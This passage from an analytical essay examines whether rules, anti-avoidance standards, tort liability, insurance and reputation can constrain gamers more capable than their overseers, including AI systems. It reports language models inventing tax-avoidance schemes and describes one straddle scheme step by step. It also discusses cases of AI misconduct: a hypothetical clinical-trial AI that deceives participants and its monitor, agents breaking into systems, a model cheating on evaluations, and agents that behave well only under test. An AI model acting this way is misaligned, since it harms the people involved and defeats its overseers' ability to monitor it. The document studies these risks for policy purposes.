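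They also used the same patch-writer, Gemini, throughout. Measuring how a capability gap affects rules would require varying the drafter's ability as well as the gamer's, as Engels and colleagues did for overseers and evaders. Gemini was probably more capable than Qwen, and its patches still left loopholes. But its job was to close loopholes one at a time after the fact, and a drafter who searched for whole classes of them in advance might do better.

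### Tax strategies written by AI

The public record is less detailed in taxation, because tax authorities don't want to publish instructions for avoiding tax. Blair-Stanek and colleagues took most of their 36 strategies from the IRS's list of abusive transactions and worked out the missing details themselves. They then used the strategies to test several language models.

Inventing a strategy from scratch was difficult for the models. They received the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and an expert graded their answers from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview got the top grade on 11 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 got it on 7. When newer models filled in a single missing step of a known strategy, the best of them got full marks only just over half the time.

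The models were also poor at recognizing failures. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable case for it. None of the altered strategies was viable, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. None of these three models called the altered strategies legally correct, but the researchers had rewritten the alterations until that was so. When the models graded other AI systems' strategies, their grades agreed only weakly with the expert's.

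An adviser who can't tell good schemes from bad ones is of limited use to either side, because the gamer would still need an expert to pick out the few that work, and a legislature would have to sort through many false alarms. But all the models tested are from 2024 or 2025, so these success rates are out of date.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It combines a fund shared by several investors with a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains what the other loses. In an invented example, the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund and each bet moves by $1 million. The fund closes the losing bet, and the taxpayer reports a loss of $900,000. The other investors then add money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 percent. When the fund closes the winning bet, the taxpayer reports a gain of $100,000. The taxpayer has reported a net loss of $800,000, although the two bets cancelled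 out. Because the fund closes both bets within the same tax year, the strategy avoids a restriction that Congress had placed on straddles.

The expert gave this strategy full marks because it worked under the legal provisions in the prompt. But in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), a Tax Notes article, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme say that it would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would probably have to report it to the IRS. A scheme can satisfy every specific provision its designer considered and still fail, because courts can look beyond those provisions to what the scheme achieves.

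### Judging the scheme afterwards

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which despite its name is a standard. Canada's version applies to a transaction, even one Parliament didn't foresee, if it produces a tax benefit, the taxpayer arranged it to get that benefit, and it abuses the purpose of the provisions it relies on.

In *Canada v. Alta Energy Luxembourg* (2021), investors had transferred their stake in a Canadian shale business to a Luxembourg company. A tax treaty exempted the company's gain of more than C$380 million. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the company. The majority held that Canada had knowingly agreed to treaty terms that allowed this, while the dissenters thought the exemption was meant for companies with real economic ties to Luxembourg.

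Two years later, in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*, the same court ruled for the government, seven to one. A struggling company had about 90 million Canadian dollars in unused losses and other tax deductions. The law would have restricted their use if a new investor took control, which normally means acquiring a majority of the votes. The investor instead used a contract to gain most of the benefits of control without acquiring that majority. The majority of the court found that this defeated the purpose of the restriction, though it complied with the wording.

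In both cases, the judges understood what the parties had done but disagreed about what the law was for. Justice Côté wrote for the majority in the first case and dissented in the second, while Justice Rowe did the reverse. A more capable gamer could exploit such disagreement without confusing anyone, by looking for places where the legislature's purpose is unclear or its purposes conflict.

The American equivalent is the economic substance doctrine, which courts developed and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than that saving. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court held that an insurance arrangement set up by an eye surgeon lacked economic substance. The arrangement was of the same general type as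 the insurance schemes that random auditors seem to have missed. A judge with the full file and expert witnesses may be able to recognize such a scheme even when an auditor has missed it.

### When the court cannot follow the scheme

A standard works only if the judge can see that a scheme defeats the law's purpose. A gamer much more capable than the judge might try to make the scheme too complicated to follow.

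Complexity alone may not be enough to get a scheme past a judge. Suppose a company moves £100 million through 40 subsidiaries in 60 steps, spends £1 million on fees, ends with £99 million, and claims a loss of £80 million. The judge can tell that the loss isn't real by comparing the company's position before and after, without following all 60 steps. This resembles measuring a car's exhaust on the road instead of reading its software. It may also explain how the Court of Appeal could dispose of the Regent Street scheme so briefly.

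A more capable gamer would make the comparison less revealing. The 60 steps might also include buying a factory, settling a debt and moving staff to another country, all of which the company had plausible reasons to do. The judge would then have to decide what the company would have done without the tax advantage, which its financial records would not show.

The gamer can also add a real but small profit. If a scheme saves £20 million in tax and is expected to earn £2 million from an investment, the company can claim a purpose other than tax. Congress foresaw this, and the American statute counts expected profit only if it is substantial compared with the tax saving. The gamer can then find an investment with a larger profit, or make it hard to say what profit anyone should have expected. If the profit is large enough, the investment is no longer a pretext and the company is doing real business,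 though perhaps not the business Parliament wanted to encourage.

The judge does have help from the tax authority's lawyers, who act like the critic in the debates before a weaker judge described above. As in those debates, the judge doesn't have to be as clever as the gamer, but the tax authority needs someone who can find the flaw and explain it in a way the judge can verify. If nobody on its side can find the flaw, the standard has the same weakness as an audit.

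### Making the gamer explain

A court could also require the gamer to explain the scheme and reject any scheme it can't understand. Greater complexity would then hurt the gamer instead of helping.

Suppose a court can follow 10 percent of a very capable gamer's schemes and 80 percent of honest but complicated transactions (invented figures). If the tax authority has to prove abuse, the gamer keeps the benefit of the 90 percent of schemes that the court can't follow. If the taxpayer has to prove that the transaction is legitimate, the gamer loses those cases too. But honest companies then lose the tax treatment they were entitled to in the 20 percent of their complicated transactions that the court can't follow.

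That drawback might shrink over time, because honest companies would have a reason to choose transactions they can explain. But some useful transactions may have no simple version.

A sufficiently capable gamer would give the court a clear, plausible and false explanation, and the judge would feel that they had understood. Requiring an explanation therefore protects the court from complexity but not from deception. It works best when the other side can test the explanation and demand the documents behind it.

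Existing anti-avoidance rules shift only part of the burden of proof to the taxpayer. In Canada, the taxpayer has to refute the claim that there was a tax benefit and that the transaction was designed to get it, but the government has to show abuse. Under the British general anti-abuse rule of 2013, HMRC has to show that the arrangements can't reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority in both countries therefore has to prove the point that a capable gamer could make hardest to prove.

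Licensing shifts the burden further, because a company must satisfy the regulator before it acts. The US government moved in this direction when it required licences for the H20. Licensing also limits the number of possible schemes, as does restricting an AI agent's access to what its task requires. But it delays legitimate activity, and few people would accept it for every business decision.

### Drafting and judging with AI

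Liu and colleagues suggest using models to look for loopholes in a proposed law before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote their tests for a similar use, and gave all 36 strategies to researchers at the IRS. They also cite Fratrič and others, who translated tax law into a formal model and had software agents search it for profitable sequences of actions. Such a search can be more systematic than asking a language model for ideas, but translating the law takes a lot of work.

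The state would have several advantages in such a contest. It sets the rules for deciding who wins, so it can create specialist tribunals or change the burden of proof. It can prepare a law in private for months and search it thoroughly for loopholes before publishing it. A rich government can also afford more computing power than most of the people it regulates, and might obtain the strongest models before they do.

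The gamer has advantages too. It can study public laws while keeping its own plans private, and companies can usually adopt new technology faster than legislatures and courts. The gamer can try many schemes and needs only a few to succeed. If the law regulates AI developers, the gamer may also have the strongest model first, and the government may have to ask it for access.

Most of the items on both lists concern money, speed, information or force. These could decide the contest, but they don't show what happens when one side is simply more capable. AI assistance also helps the drafters only until they finish writing, and a law drafted with the best model of 2027 may have to withstand the models of 2030. The legislature can reduce this problem by searching its existing laws for loopholes again whenever a stronger model appears and by letting an agency amend them quickly.

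A standard stays effective longer than a rule because the judge and the tax authority can use whatever tools exist when the case comes up. The drawback is the cost of each case. Today one test case can settle the tax bills of everyone who bought the same scheme from the same adviser. If AI can design a different scheme for every taxpayer, each scheme would need its own case. At the invented figure of £50,000 a case used above, 10,000 schemes would cost £500 million to judge, and the taxpayers could keep the money while they waited.

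AI could make standards cheaper to apply and more predictable by estimating how a court would rule on a proposed transaction. Honest taxpayers would benefit, but gamers could revise a scheme until the system predicted that a court would allow it, as the solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to satisfy a fixed judge. Courts would need to remain free to disagree with the estimate.

Defences against loopholes seem most likely to work for a small body of important law, such as controls on the most dangerous uses of AI. A government could search those rules repeatedly for loopholes, back them with a broad standard and require a licence for anything unusual. It could not easily do the same for all of tax, company and employment law, where many provisions have never been seriously searched.

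## Liability for harm

Under strict liability, a court can make the gamer pay damages without having foreseen or understood the scheme. It only has to find that someone suffered harm and that the gamer caused it. A legislature that writes a rule, by contrast, has to foresee the scheme, and a judge who applies an anti-avoidance standard has to understand it.

*Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger and someone who blasts with dynamite nearby. If the tiger bites off your hand or the rubble hits you, the person responsible owes you compensation even if they took reasonable precautions. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks however careful people are. For most other accidents, the claimant has to show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

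### Letting the firm find the precaution

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, compare what the state needs to know under strict liability and fault-based liability. In their example, a firm can either discharge a pollutant or pay to transport it to a waste site. Under strict liability, the state needs to know only the harm. To decide whether the firm was at fault, it also needs to know what transport would have cost.

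Suppose the pollution would do $3 million of harm and transport would cost $2 million (invented figures). A firm that has to pay for the harm will choose transport. If its chemists discover how to neutralize the waste for $500,000, it will do that instead, and the state doesn't have to know about the method. A more skilled firm finds cheaper precautions, so its skill benefits the people living nearby. This is the best reason to expect liability to keep working when audits and rules don't.

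Weil (2024) makes a similar argument about AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Government agencies understand the most advanced systems less well than the companies that build them, and nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe. Regulation can make companies adopt existing safety practices, but a company that expects to pay for any harm also has a reason to look for new ones.

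However, a firm pays only for the harm that a court attributes to it. Suppose an accident has a 10 percent chance of happening, a court would then hold the firm liable 80 percent of the time, and the damages would be $50 million. The firm's expected liability is then $4 million. The firm can halve this by halving the chance of the accident or by halving the chance that anyone traces the accident to it, but only the first prevents any harm. As with any other measure, a skilled firm will lower its expected liability in whichever way is cheaper.

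### How large the sanction has to be

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in another way. If an offence brings in Y, and the offender has a probability p of receiving a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

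pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here U is the utility of a given amount of money. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pf. Liability therefore deters such a person only if the chance of paying, multiplied by the sanction, is at least as large as the gain:

p × f ≥ gain

As an illustration, take a firm that can gain $10 million by gaming.

| Chance that a court holds the firm liable | Smallest sanction that deters |
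|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 5% | $200 million |
| 0.5% | $2 billion |

By this arithmetic, an overseer who catches fewer gamers can compensate by raising the sanction. Becker points out that this can even be cheaper, because catching people takes police and courts, while a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one.

Even when the firm can pay, a larger sanction compensates only imperfectly for a lower chance of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell cite research suggesting that juries may convict less readily when penalties are high, and that offenders may put more effort into avoiding detection. For example, a firm that cuts its chance of being caught from 50 to 25 percent saves an expected $5 million if the sanction is $20 million, but $50 million if the sanction is $200 million. Becker also cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance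 of punishment usually affected offending more than its severity did. In his model, this means the offenders like taking risks, and a tenfold increase in the sanction doesn't fully offset a tenfold fall in the chance of punishment for such people.

The overseer also has to know how far to raise the sanction. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for people who are indifferent to risk, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. If a firm causes $50 million of harm and the court knows it catches one such firm in 20, the fine should be $1 billion. But to know that probability, the court must know how many cases it misses. The American tax authority struggled to estimate its own missed cases even with a large random sample. If a gamer becomes better at hiding, the probability of catching it falls without the overseer noticing, and a fine that used to deter no longer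 does.

### When the gamer cannot pay

Suppose the firm with $10 million to gain has assets of $100 million. It can't lose more than that, so liability fails to deter it once the chance of paying falls below 10 percent. At 5 percent, its expected loss is $5 million, and this stays the same whether the judge orders it to pay $200 million or $2 billion. (If the court can also seize the $10 million gain, the firm has $110 million to lose and the threshold is about 9 percent.)

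Shavell (1986) analyses this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Injurers are judgment proof if they can't pay the full amount a court says they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. They may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

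This makes the choice between strict liability and negligence harder. Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because an injurer who takes proper care then owes nothing. Suppose that a firm with only $40 million could cause an accident that would do $100 million of damage, and that a $3 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident from 10 to 5 percent. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $5 million of expected damage.

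| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4 million | $2 million | Saves the $3 million and takes the risk |
| Negligence | $4 million | $0 | Takes the precaution |

Negligence works better here, but only because the court knows that the precaution exists and that a reasonable firm would have taken it. Under strict liability the court needs to know less, but the firm needs enough money to pay the damages. If the firm can't pay them and is much more capable than the court, neither rule works well.

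An injurer can lack assets without being more capable than the overseer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers whom nobody catches from injurers who can't pay, which earlier work had treated as the same problem. Skill at concealment mostly affects whether an injurer is caught. But a skilled gamer can also make itself unable to pay, for instance by running its dangerous business through a subsidiary with no assets. One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to the parent company. Another is criminal punishment, since a manager with no money may still fear prison.

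### An explosion and a slow leak

A gamer's chance of having to pay for harm depends heavily on the kind of harm. For example, the managers of a chemical plant might find a clever way to pass safety inspections without making the plant safe.

In one version, a storage tank explodes and destroys 40 houses. The residents know what happened and whose tank it was, and Polinsky and Shavell observe that private lawsuits work well in such cases because the victims already know who injured them. The court doesn't have to find out how the managers fooled the inspectors. More ingenious managers would have fooled them for longer, but the company would still have to pay for the houses.

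In the other version, the tank slowly leaks a solvent into the water supply of 10,000 people instead of exploding. Over ten years, 100 of them would have developed a certain disease anyway, and the solvent causes ten more cases. The normal number varies by about ten in either direction, so 110 cases look like chance.

Suppose someone nevertheless discovers the leak and works out exactly how dangerous it was. The chance that any particular patient fell ill because of the solvent is 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. A civil court normally requires proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every patient may lose. Under strict liability, patients would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation.

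The next table uses invented probabilities to show what happens if the managers become much more capable. The gain is still $10 million.

| Harm | Managers as capable as the overseer | Managers far more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 90% chance of paying, $11 million needed to deter | 90% chance of paying, $11 million needed to deter |
| Leak | 20% chance of paying, $50 million needed to deter | 2% chance of paying, $500 million needed to deter |

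A company with $100 million is deterred in every case except the last. Liability hardly depends on the capability gap when the harm and who caused it are both obvious. When either is hidden, someone has to detect it, and liability weakens for the same reasons an audit does.

Even after an explosion, a very skilled gamer might escape liability by planting evidence that a supplier's faulty valve was to blame. A cyberattack can do obvious damage without revealing who carried it out. A gamer can also choose which sort of harm to risk. If courts reliably punish explosions and seldom punish leaks, a company looking for the cheapest way to cut corners will choose one that risks a leak.

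Delay weakens liability further. At an interest rate of 5 percent, paying $100 million in 20 years is equivalent to paying about $38 million today. Liability would then deter our company only if its chance of paying were at least 27 percent, instead of 10 percent. After 20 years, the company may also have closed, and its managers may have retired.

When a harm is hard to observe, an overseer can sometimes penalize the release that is expected to cause it. Polinsky and Shavell's definition of strict liability allows sanctions for expected as well as actual harm, so the state could charge the company for each kilogram of solvent that escapes without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Measuring Volkswagen's exhaust on the road had a similar advantage, since nobody with a lung disease could have traced the illness to a particular car. Someone must still know that the substance is dangerous and have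 an instrument whose readings the company can't manipulate.

Whether liability suits AI therefore depends on which of these harms AI causes. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where taxing emissions makes more sense than lawsuits because each ton of carbon dioxide adds a fairly well understood risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. He thinks it is hard to know in advance how much risk an AI company's decision adds, but he expects the resulting harms to be more concentrated and easier to trace, though not perfectly. That seems reasonable for an AI that crashes a power grid, but less convincing for one that makes thousands of slightly biased lending decisions or is skilled enough to make its harms look accidental.

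Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. As the capability gap widens, the gamer knows more about the risk, which favors liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the gamer. But the gamer also becomes more likely to escape a lawsuit, which weakens the case for liability.

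### Who pays when the gamer is an AI

Liability for what an AI system does falls mostly on the company that developed it and the business that uses it, because the system itself may own nothing and may not be deterred by a fine.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how existing American law might apply to agents built on large language models. If a court treats the agent as a product, the injured person can sue any company in the supply chain over a defect in the agent's design, manufacture or warnings. This liability is usually strict, although for design defects a court may compare the product with safer alternatives, which resembles a negligence test. If the court treats the agent as providing a service, the business using it may be liable for choosing or supervising it carelessly. The business may also be vicariously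 liable for the agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. Software has features of both products and services, so the law doesn't settle which approach applies.

These approaches could give quite different results for an act that nobody authorized. Suppose a retailer tells an agent to negotiate with suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find out its lowest price. Vicarious liability covers acts within the scope of the job, so the retailer will argue that the break-in fell outside it. If the supplier claims poor supervision instead, it has to show that a reasonable business would have done more. Gabison and Xian list deception and scheming among the behaviours that can prevent people from monitoring an agent reliably, so a more deceptive agent may give its user a better defence.

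A California law, Assembly Bill 316, has addressed part of this problem since January 2026. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that no one could have foreseen it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove fault. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that it caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and it is at least likely to be true. This helps when the gamer is more capable than the court, because the court's confusion no longer automatically favours the defendant. But the victim still has to notice an injury and suspect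 the product. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

Court decisions so far mostly concern chatbot output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot misstated the refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenager. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

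Neither case involved an agent doing something its developer had forbidden. No developer appears to have paid damages for such an act, although some incidents may qualify, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. How courts would treat such an act is still largely a matter of prediction.

### Paying for what nobody can control

Making developers liable may seem pointless if they don't know how to control their systems. Shavell says that extending liability to a second party reduces risk to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. A developer that has already taken every precaution it knows of can't take more in response to a larger fine.

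A developer can still decide whether to sell a system that it cannot make safer. Suppose an agent earns its developer $50 million a year and has a 1 percent annual chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and no known precaution reduces that chance. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society would be better off without the agent.

| Developer's position | Expected payment per year | Decision |
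|---|---|---|
| Strictly liable, with at least $10 billion | $100 million | Withdraws the agent |
| Strictly liable, with $1 billion | $10 million | Keeps selling it |
| Liable only for negligence | $0 | Keeps selling it |

Strict liability works even if the developer cannot control the agent's behaviour, as long as the developer controls its release and could pay for the harm it might cause. The threat of liability could also lead the developer to invest in research until a useful precaution exists. A negligence rule gives the developer little reason to do this, because taking the known precautions is enough to avoid paying.

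### Charging for near misses

No developer has enough money to pay for the largest harms. Weil adds that a catastrophe could leave no working legal system to enforce a judgment. He proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when their AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused one.

In his example, an AI runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI that monitors it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the ordinary compensation.

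Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the actual damages. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and suggests that it may violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil replies that state courts can change the doctrine, and that legislatures could do it faster.

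The calculation also requires a court to understand a lot about the AI. If the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2 percent they would have been $20 billion. Weil agrees that this is difficult, but says that regulators have to estimate the same risk before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. This is a good argument for liability over regulation, but strict liability loses its main attraction if the court has to understand the gamer.

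The proposal also depends on near misses. Weil concedes that developers will take too much risk if they are confident that no warning will come before the catastrophe. In the clinical trial, the AI revealed its misalignment by misbehaving for the sake of a minor goal. He notes that it could have done more harm by hiding its misalignment until it had a better opportunity. A system that waits like this gives no one grounds to sue in the meantime, and the most capable systems are the most likely to manage this.

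Developers might also reduce the near misses without reducing the risk behind them. Weil recognizes that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could train its agents never to deceive participants in clinical trials. It would then face fewer costly lawsuits, which an outsider might take as evidence of safety. If the agents were still as willing to deceive people elsewhere, the developer would have gamed the measure.

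*The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists further cases where lawsuits are a poor tool, though none of them depends on how skilled the AI is. Election misinformation is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. Developers may move to countries with weaker laws and keep their assets there. Governments can often exempt themselves from liability, and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

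### Insurance and the return of the auditor

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount rising as their systems gain potentially dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy its system. The premium would make the company pay for the risk immediately, even if its managers didn't believe in it. He was still advocating this when Harvard College (2026) announced his talk on strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages.

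In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance solves the judgment-proof problem only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. They then charge careless customers more, which leads everyone to take the right amount of care. If insurers can't see this, customers lose nothing by being careless, so they take no care at all. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage. Its insurer can check whether a safety device is there but may not be able to tell how well the staff are trained, so the utility saves money on training.

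An AI's disposition to misbehave is much more like the training than the safety device. To price the risk, the insurer has to examine the system, and it faces the same difficulties as any other auditor. METR's testers couldn't even establish how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, because the model cheated on their tasks. Compulsory insurance therefore shifts the job of understanding the AI from the court to the insurer.

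Compulsory insurance would still discourage some dangerous projects. An insurer that can't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones may still roughly know the average loss, and charging every developer for it would keep out those whose systems aren't worth the risk. But this works only if insurers are willing to cover the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reviews the conventional criteria, which include losses that occur at random, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. The loss from a catastrophe may have no useful upper limit, and losses aren't random when an AI chooses to misbehave at the moment that will benefit it most.

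*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, as it has for some other risks too large for private companies. If the government could charge developers according to their risk, the charges would lead to less litigation than punitive damages and show developers more clearly what to fix. Nuclear power provides a precedent. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability and required them to insure themselves up to the cap, while society bore the rest. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies lessons from nuclear power to AI and argues that clear liability and compulsory insurance can direct resources towards modelling risks and designing safer systems, though they can't replace regulation.

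Weil rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. Capping an operator's liability does less damage with nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe. He wants AI developers to bear the whole risk because nobody else knows how to reduce it. The disagreement matters less if nobody can estimate the risk, because then a government can't price an insurance policy accurately and a jury can't calculate the damages.

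### Giving the AI duties or property of its own

A different approach is to make the law apply directly to the AI, which it currently doesn't. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI told to follow the law has no legal duties to follow, just as a cow would have none.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties about as broad as those of humans, and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. An agent would refuse to break the law even if its user told it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, describes the resulting status as legal actorship without legal personhood, because the AI would have duties without gaining all the rights of a person. It finds a comparable status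 in Spanish law.

This avoids Becker's condition. An agent that obeys the law because of its design doesn't need to fear a sanction, so it doesn't matter that it owns nothing or that nobody would catch it. Weil thinks something like this may be necessary for AI used by governments, which lawsuits constrain poorly. But the developer and the overseer have to find out whether the design worked. An agent that recognizes a test can obey the law during the test and break it afterwards. It may also follow the wording of its duties while exploiting their loopholes, as language models did with the amended regulations.

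Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's 2024 article "AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, mainly to make peaceful trade with humans more attractive to an AI than conflict. Property would also give the AI something a court could take. If an AI had $5 million and wanted to keep it, at least a 2 percent chance of being caught and losing it could deter the AI from gaming worth $100,000.

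Liability would then bind the AI as it binds a company, with the same weaknesses. The AI might hide the harm, or spend or move its money before anyone sued. Kolt's warning also applies, since an agent that cares about its own wealth has a motive to cheat that an agent without property lacks. If the AI could do $10 billion of damage, a $5 million deposit would cover very little of it.

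## Reputation and the value of future dealings

A gamer can lose business when people learn what it did, even if no court orders it to pay. Customers buy elsewhere, lenders charge more, and partners start checking what they used to take on trust. Reputation deters a gamer that expects these losses to outweigh what it gains from gaming.

Customers can leave on a mere suspicion, without having to win a lawsuit, so reputation can protect promises too vague for a judge to enforce, such as a restaurant's promise of a good meal. Customers can also leave over a false rumour. Unlike conscience, reputation gives a firm no reason to be honest when it is sure its customers will never find out.

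### When future business outweighs a one-time gain

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argue that the threat of losing repeat customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises only if the price is far enough above the firm's recoverable costs. The present value of the profits it would lose on future sales must exceed what it would gain by cheating.

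The gamer may also escape notice, and it may have other ways to earn a living. Allowing for both, reputation deters a one-time gain if

gain ≤ p × δm / (1 − δ)

Here p is the chance that the gamer's partners find out and leave. The margin, m, is how much more the relationship is worth to the gamer each period than the gamer's best alternative. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 next period. This is Becker's condition for deterrence, with lost business in place of the fine.

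Suppose the relationship is worth 1 more per period to the gamer than the alternative, and the discount factor is 0.9. A gamer who loses the relationship forgoes 0.9 for the next period, 0.81 for the one after, and so on, for a total of 9.

| Chance of exposure | Margin over the best alternative | Largest gain that reputation deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
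| 10% | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Skill can weaken reputation as a deterrent in two ways. A more skilled gamer is better at hiding its gaming, which lowers p, and can more easily find other work that pays nearly as well, which lowers m. These effects multiply, so reputation deters only a fiftieth as much in the last row as in the first.

The margin doesn't have to shrink. A surgeon with a rare specialism may be worth far more at the one hospital with the right equipment than anywhere else, and so would lose a lot if dismissed. Money spent on a brand has a similar effect, because it is wasted if customers stop trusting the name.

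The strength of this check also depends on customers' alternatives. If the gamer is much better than anyone else at the job, customers may stay even after learning that it cheats. The gamer then loses little from being exposed, even if the exposure is very public.

Competition usually protects customers, but it can also weaken reputation. Klein and Leffler find that for reputation to keep a firm honest, the price generally has to be above the perfectly competitive one, because a firm that makes no profit on future sales has nothing to lose. Carlier and Davidson note that competition between AI systems could keep agency rents down. Lower rents would also give an agent less reason to stay honest, so a principal may do better to leave it some rent.

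Reputation also works poorly against rare, large gains. In the first row of the table, a gamer who could gain 20 by cheating will do so even if exposure is certain. A patient gamer could turn down every small opportunity for years and then cheat once for a large gain. Until then, its partners couldn't tell from its record whether it was honest or had never been offered enough.

### What accounting fraud costs a company

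When news of misconduct breaks, a company's share price usually falls by what investors expect the misconduct to cost it. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) uses these falls to estimate reputational losses. It covers all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which the US government took action against companies for misrepresenting their finances.

The legal penalties were mostly small. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and the median fine was $890,000. But companies lost 38 percent of their market value on average when the news came out.

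Some of that fall only corrects an inflated price. Suppose a company has $100 of assets on its books and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150. If managers invent another $10 of assets, the value rises to $165, and it should drop back to $150 when the truth comes out, even if nobody punishes the company or trusts it less. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that companies later wrote off. They subtracted the correction and the legal penalties from the total loss and counted the rest as lost reputation. For the 384 companies with enough data, the results were as follows.

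| Part of the loss | Amount | Share | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and class-action settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |

By this estimate, companies lost about seven and a half times as much through reputation as through legal penalties. A few giant cases dominate the totals, since the median company lost only $21.5 million. But the result doesn't depend on those cases, and reputation's share rose to 92 percent when Karpoff and colleagues used medians instead.

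A weakness of the method is that it counts any loss it can't otherwise explain as "lost reputation". That includes the time managers have to spend on the investigation and any expensive new controls the company may need. The correction could also be larger than the write-offs suggest. But it would have to be about 3.7 times as large as estimated to account for all of the "lost reputation", and the estimate is already generous because it includes write-offs that had nothing to do with the fraud.

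The pattern across companies also fits the theory. Reputation accounted for more of the loss at companies that did research or had many intangible assets, and these companies rely more on promises that are hard to put in a contract.

The chance of exposure is much less certain. There were 40 percent as many enforcement actions as corrections to published accounts over the period. If every correction meant misconduct, and every case of misconduct led to a correction, the government would have caught about 40 percent of offenders. If half the corrections were innocent, it would have caught about 80 percent. Karpoff and colleagues call these estimates very rough. Neither includes fraud that nobody noticed, which would be the most common kind if the gamers were much more capable than the investigators.

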